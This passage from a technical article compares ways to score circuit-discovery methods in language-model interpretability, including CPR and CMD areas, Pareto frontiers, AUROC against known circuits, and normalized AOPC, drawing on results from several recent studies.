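If one curve is higher at every size, its method has the higher CPR however the sizes are weighted. If the curves cross, either method can come first, depending on the weights. The same is true of CMD, with the distance from f = 1 in place of f. It is therefore worth checking whether the curves cross before ranking two methods by area.

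### Fixing the size or the faithfulness

The simplest alternatives are to compare f at one circuit size, or to compare the smallest circuits that reach a chosen f. Neither mixes small and large circuits, but both require a cut-off, which decides the winner if the curves cross:

| Comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| f at 1% of the edges | 0.85 | 0 |
| f at 10% of the edges | 0.9 | 1 |
| Smallest budget with f of at least 0.8 | 1% | 10% |
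| Smallest budget with f of at least 0.95 | 100% | 10% |

Comparing methods at one circuit size can reveal a failure that hardly changes the area. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests circuits with 5% of the edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, f was 0.94 for exact patching, 0.73 for EAP-IG and 0.07 for EAP. Across all tasks and models, when circuits were tested on the kind of prompt used to find them, f was above 0.3 in all 69 measurements for EAP-IG but below 0.3 in 17 of 59 for EAP. In MIB, EAP and EAP-IG-inputs have the same CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.03). MIB's EAP circuits can't be the same as the ones in that paper, because an f of 0.07 at 5% would add 0.037 to CMD by itself. The two studies use different counterfactual prompts, which may explain the difference.

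The result at one size also depends on how researchers measure performance. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on their copying task, using circuits of equal size. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to EAP-IG ranking each edge separately, which can leave the selected edges disconnected. The measure probably contributes too, because accuracy requires the right token to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while a logit difference only compares the right answer with specific wrong ones. A circuit could therefore have a fairly high f but almost no accuracy. MIB's baselines do not include ACDC, so its tables can't be used to determine which method is better.

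Researchers who want one circuit to study often fix the faithfulness instead, usually by taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers at least 80% of the model's performance. The resulting size is easy to understand because it is the number of edges someone would have to inspect. But a curve can reach the target and then fall below it again. In the five-edge example from the section on building curves, magnitude selection gives f = 1.17 with two edges, 0.77 with three and 1.07 with four, so it passes 0.8 twice. A minimum of 0.8 also allows any amount of overshoot, which a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 would limit. The size is also only approximate with MIB's budgets. If a method misses the target at 1% and reaches it at 2%, the smallest circuit in GPT-2 small could have anywhere from 325 to 649 edges.

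The area is closely related to this measure. Let k(t) be the smallest proportion of edges with which a method reaches f = t. If the curve starts at 0, never falls and never exceeds 1, then

CMD = ∫₀¹ k(t) dt

CMD is the smallest circuit size that reaches a given faithfulness target, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. A narrowly loses to B because of the targets above 0.9. A reaches every target up to 0.9 with at most 2% of the edges, but the targets between 0.9 and 1 fall on the straight line that MIB draws from the 50% circuit to the full model, so they need 75% of the edges on average. Because they are a tenth of all targets, they contribute 0.075 of A's total CMD of 0.078. Someone satisfied with f = 0.85 has no reason to count them.

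### Circuits that no other circuit beats

Another option is to pool the circuits from all methods and discard the dominated ones. A circuit is dominated if another is smaller and at least as faithful, or the same size and more faithful. The remaining circuits form the Pareto frontier. If we ignore the smallest circuits, which recover nothing, the frontier for A and B consists of A's circuits at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% and B's circuit at 10%. The full model is not on it because B's 10% circuit is smaller and equally faithful.

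The frontier does not rank A and B overall, but it is more informative than two nearly equal CPRs because it shows that A is the better choice for a small circuit and B for full faithfulness. A method with no circuits on the frontier offers no advantage at any of the sizes tested.

Makou and colleagues used a frontier to choose how strictly ACDC should prune. They ran it with 11 thresholds on each model and measured the proportion of edges left and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They kept only the thresholds on the frontier, where no other threshold gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence, then chose one per model. The chosen circuit had 4.3% of the edges and a divergence of 0.29 in Pythia-410m, and 2.6% and 0.50 in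 Pythia-1.4b. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so the reported size depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

KL divergence is easier to use for a frontier than f because it has a known best value. If higher f always counts as better, a large circuit with f = 3 stays on the frontier even when a much smaller one matches the full model exactly. Ranking circuits by their distance from f = 1 avoids this. Any frontier also tends to include circuits that did well by luck, because it keeps the best of many noisy measurements. Makou and colleagues limited this problem by choosing thresholds on validation prompts and reporting results on separate test prompts.

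### Random circuits of the same size

The methods above compare circuits with each other. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes statistical tests for single circuits. Some of these tests compare the circuit with random circuits from the same model, to show whether its faithfulness is unusual or many other sets of components would be as faithful.

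Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. A circuit no better than a random set would do this only about 1% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary. However, the test is easy to pass. The random edges did not have to connect, and MIB's random control suggests that even half of a model's edges, chosen at random, can recover almost nothing. The test also cannot rank the circuits, since all 75 passed.

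Circuits that differ only slightly from the proposed one are a harder comparison. Geng and colleagues produced such circuits by replacing random edges of hand-traced circuits with edges from outside, keeping the size constant. For the IOI circuit, which has 963 edges in their version, they measured how often the edited circuits gave the same answer as the full model:

| Edges replaced | None | 1 edge | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
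|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the full model | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 66.2% | 53.0% |

The hand-traced circuit clearly outperforms versions that share 95% of its edges, which is much stronger evidence for its particular edges than outperforming unrelated circuits would be. But it does not outperform versions with a single edge replaced, so the test provides little evidence about whether each individual edge belongs in the circuit.

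All these comparisons depend on the kind of ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The toolkit therefore reports six checks instead of one score. This shows where the checks disagree, but users still have to decide which ones matter most when no method does best on all of them.

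### The area under the ROC curve

Circuit discovery had an area score before CPR and CMD. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), who introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated discovery as a classification problem. A circuit from earlier work serves as the reference, and a good method should include its edges and leave out all others. At each threshold, two rates describe the result:

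true positive rate = reference edges found / all reference edges

false positive rate = other edges included / all other edges

Plotting the first rate against the second for many thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUROC, is 1 if a method adds every reference edge before any other edge, and 0.5 on average if the order is random. For a method that ranks edges, the AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge. Suppose a network has five edges and the two reference edges rank first and fourth. The first ranks above all three non-reference edges and the fourth ranks above one, so the reference edge ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

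This score requires no ablation once a method has scored the edges, and it is clear what a perfect result would be. CPR and CMD have neither advantage, but they also work for tasks where the circuit is unknown.

Researchers still use the AUROC. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) uses it to evaluate a faster version of ACDC. ACDC tests one edge at a time, so the faster version keeps 32-bit precision for the attention head under test and reduces the precision of the rest of the model. This cut the running time on GPT-2 by about 80%. Rounding the whole model to 8 bits did not work, because many effects were too small to represent at that precision and became 0. On IOI, the original ACDC has an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.97, depending on the measure it uses for pruning. The AUROC is a good way to check whether a faster procedure still finds the expected edges. However, the paper calls it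 a measure of faithfulness, even though calculating it doesn't involve running a circuit.

A high AUROC does not guarantee that small circuits are correct. In Geng and colleagues' version, the IOI circuit contains 963 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, leaving 31,528 outside it. If a method ranked 1,000 wrong edges first and then all 963 right ones, its AUROC would be 30,528 / 31,528 = 0.97, but every circuit with up to 1,000 edges would be entirely wrong. Much as with the size weighting in CPR, these small circuits have little effect on the score because a thousand edges take up only about 3% of the horizontal axis.

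The reference circuit may also be a poor standard. Geng and colleagues tested the hand-traced circuit for completing Python docstrings, one of the tasks in *PAHQ*, and it gave the full model's answer on 34.0% of test prompts. Circuits of the same size averaged 36.0% when found by ACDC and 37.2% when found by Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. The differences are small, but a method would lose AUROC for including edges outside the reference circuit, even if they made its circuit behave more like the model.

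There may not even be a single right list of edges. When Makou and colleagues repeated ACDC on new samples of the same kind of input, two circuits from Pythia-1.4b shared on average 39% of the edges found in either one, compared with 80% for Pythia-70m. Circuits with different edges still worked on each other's inputs in most cases, and Makou and colleagues conclude that many different sets of edges can implement the same computation. If so, an AUROC based on one of these sets would penalize methods for finding the others.

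### Normalized areas in input attribution

Research on input attribution went through a similar discussion about area scores. Input attribution methods score the parts of an input, such as words or image regions, by how much they contributed to a model's output. A common test deletes these parts in order of their scores, highest first, and records how far the output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, summarized the resulting curve with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

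AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · sum over i = 0 to L of: (p₀ − pᵢ)

Here p₀ is the output for the intact input, pᵢ is the output after i deletions, and L is the number of deletions. A high AOPC means the output falls early, so the method has put the important parts first. The faithfulness curve runs in the opposite direction, from a few components to the whole model, but a method scores better on both areas when it ranks the important parts highest.

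Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, objected that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on the model. If a model relies on one word, deleting that word first makes the output collapse at once. If another model bases the same decision on several redundant words, no order of deletion can make its output fall that quickly. A low AOPC can therefore reflect the model and not the attribution method. They rescale each score between its limits:

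normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

An invented example shows the effect of this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| AOPC of the method | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Normalized AOPC | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The method is close to the best possible result on Model 1 and far from it on Model 2, even though it seems to do better on Model 2. For short inputs, trying every order of deletion finds the limits. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. They found that normalization can radically change comparisons between models.

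The same rescaling would help with CPR and CMD, whose attainable limits are unknown. Methods would keep their order on any one model and task, because the same linear formula would apply to all their scores, but averages over several models and tasks would change, since columns with a wide range currently count for more.

But finding the limits is much harder for circuits. A text may have a few hundred words, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Beam search would have to test all of them just to choose the first edge, which takes about as much compute as a full round of exact patching. A rough substitute could be to set random circuits to 0 and the best published result to 1. Every score would then change whenever someone published a better method, but averages over tasks would be fairer than they are now.

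### Scores on models with known circuits

Results on MIB's small IOI model, whose circuit is known, give little support for the idea that a good area score reliably shows a method has found the mechanism. Exact patching has the best CPR and CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, but in MIB's small model it ranks the known circuit's edges worse than random scores do (an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44).

An AUROC of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit only 28% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, close to EAP's 0.73. Exact patching scores may therefore contain information about the known circuit but rank the edges in the wrong direction. This could happen if many true edges have negative scores and the AUROC uses signed scores. Chance also plays some role, since random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44. For the reasons given earlier,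 the contrast with GPT-2 is only suggestive.

Geng and colleagues provide broader evidence from ten small InterpBench models with known circuits. For each model, they ran EAP-IG 30 times, producing circuits with as many edges as the known one, and measured how often these circuits and the known one gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On average, the EAP-IG circuits agreed with the full model more often than the known circuit did in nine models, and equally often in the tenth. In one model, they agreed 99.8% of the time and the known circuit 97.3%. Choosing the circuit that behaves most like the full model would therefore often mean rejecting the known circuit.

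Part of this comes from how Geng and colleagues count edges. InterpBench defines its circuits by nodes, so they keep every outgoing edge of each node in the known circuit. In one model, this turns 30 listed edges into 587. Many of the added edges probably do little for the task, and EAP-IG can choose the same number of edges but include more useful ones. Still, behaviour alone would not have identified the real circuit.

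### When the worse circuit scores higher

In their October 2026 study, Geng and colleagues also tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP with 30 random seeds on each task, always at the size of the published circuit. They compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task, so differences in size or method could not explain the results.

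The worse circuit of a pair is the one with the lower behaviour score, which is the share of 100 new prompts on which a circuit matches the full model's answer, right or wrong (or, for greater-than, gives a valid one). A pair is misranked if the worse circuit nevertheless has the lower KL divergence on a separate set of 100 prompts. To measure behaviour, Geng and colleagues always ablated with values from other prompts. For KL divergence, they also tried mean and zero ablation. These are the results for the four tasks with hand-traced circuits:

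| | Misranked, values from other prompts | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in behaviour, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With mean ablation, KL divergence is only slightly better than chance at choosing between two EAP-IG circuits. Some of the increase from the first column to the next two is expected, because the two scores compared in those later columns come from different kinds of ablation.

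The last column makes the misranking rates in the first look less serious. When KL divergence misranked a pair, choosing the circuit it favoured lost only one or two percentage points on average. Each behaviour score comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a loss of 1.1 points is about three answers out of 300. Noise must account for some of these cases, since two equally good circuits with slightly different measured scores would be misranked about half the time. Noise may also partly explain why EAP-IG has the highest rate in the first column. Its circuits had average behaviour scores of 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on greater-than, which leaves little difference to detect on those tasks. Its averages on the other two tasks were lower, at 83.0% and 34.5%.

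Noise cannot explain all of the misranking. In a separate experiment with edited versions of the hand-traced circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed in behaviour by at least five points, even though both scores used values from other prompts. With zero ablation on the greater-than task, 53% of pairs were misranked, at an average loss of 25.5 points. Misranking is therefore a real problem, but the 13–24% range reflects how often it happens more than how large the losses are.

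Small changes to the ablation can reverse a ranking. In 60 of the 100 misranked pairs that Geng and colleagues examined in detail, restoring the original signals at about 5% of the affected nodes made the better circuit score higher. In a typical case, they had to restore only 17 connections, all leading into one node.

The study does not calculate CPR or CMD. Its closest test to CPR uses logit difference. For two circuits on the same model and task, f and logit difference give the same order, because the full-model and empty-circuit values are the same for both circuits. Logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs over all four methods, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. Comparing values of f at one size therefore probably has a similar error rate, and CPR makes this comparison at ten sizes. No equivalent test exists for CMD, which uses the distance from f = 1. Adding up ten sizes could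 average out random errors, but not a consistent advantage for circuits that suit the replacement values.

### Variants of the same task

A circuit can also have a good curve on one set of prompts and a poor one on slightly different prompts. The May 2026 paper *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks. For IOI, the variants included prompts with three people, passive sentences, and letters instead of names ("Person X and Person Y went to the store"). The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

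They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit's f was lower than that of the circuit found on the target variant, by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. At 5% of the edges, 136 pairs of variants gave these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one circuit does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In all three models, circuits found on prompts with names failed when letters replaced the names, and circuits found with letters failed on prompts with names. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with names had f = 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found with letters. On prompts with names, the circuit found with letters had f = 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found with names.

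An even smaller change had a larger effect in a task called entity binding. The prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and then asks for the contents of one box. The task and sentence form stayed the same, and only the position of the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first box had f = 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box. The circuit found on questions about the last box had f = 0.93 on questions about that box.

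The paper also plots curves from 0.1% to 100% of the edges for each variant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the curve for the first-box circuit gets lower as the question moves to boxes further down the list. On IOI, the curves separate mostly at small sizes, and some circuits match or exceed their original faithfulness on a changed prompt at certain sizes. All curves have to meet at f = 1 for the full model, so differences between variants are largest where the area gives them the least weight. The gap of 0.66 on questions about the last box would add less than 0.03 to CMD at the 5% budget.

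MIB's hidden IOI prompts contain new names and objects, so its private scores do not cover changes like these. Researchers could easily cover them by calculating CPR and CMD separately for each variant. The paper does not report areas, but its code release is to include the faithfulness values at all ten sizes, which would be enough to calculate them.

A failed transfer is better evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms than a difference in their edges. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the two circuits still shared 30–48% of the edges in either circuit, compared with 58% for circuits from two halves of the same data. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits sometimes overlapped just as little but still worked on each other's inputs.

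### Comparing methods and certifying circuits

A reasonable reply to most of these objections is that Mueller and colleagues offer CPR and CMD for comparing methods, not for certifying a circuit, and include the model with a known circuit as a separate check. A benchmark can identify the better of two methods even if neither finds the complete mechanism. Without a score that works on ordinary models, researchers could compare methods only on the few tasks with hand-traced circuits.

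This reply is a good answer to the results on task variants, which concern what one can conclude from a single circuit. It is a weaker answer to misranking, which is a failure of comparison. However, the pairs that Geng and colleagues tested came from the same method and were often almost equally good. The gap between EAP-IG-inputs and random circuits in MIB is far too large for errors of this kind to reverse. Such errors might reverse gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 in CMD between the leading methods, particularly if one method's circuits happen to suit counterfactual ablation better.

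The reply also leaves users of the method to certify the circuits they find. A researcher might choose EAP-IG-inputs because of its CPR and use it to explain how Qwen finds an object in a list. The benchmark score would be a good reason to choose the method, but the researcher would have to test other positions in the list to discover that a circuit found on the first box fails on the last.
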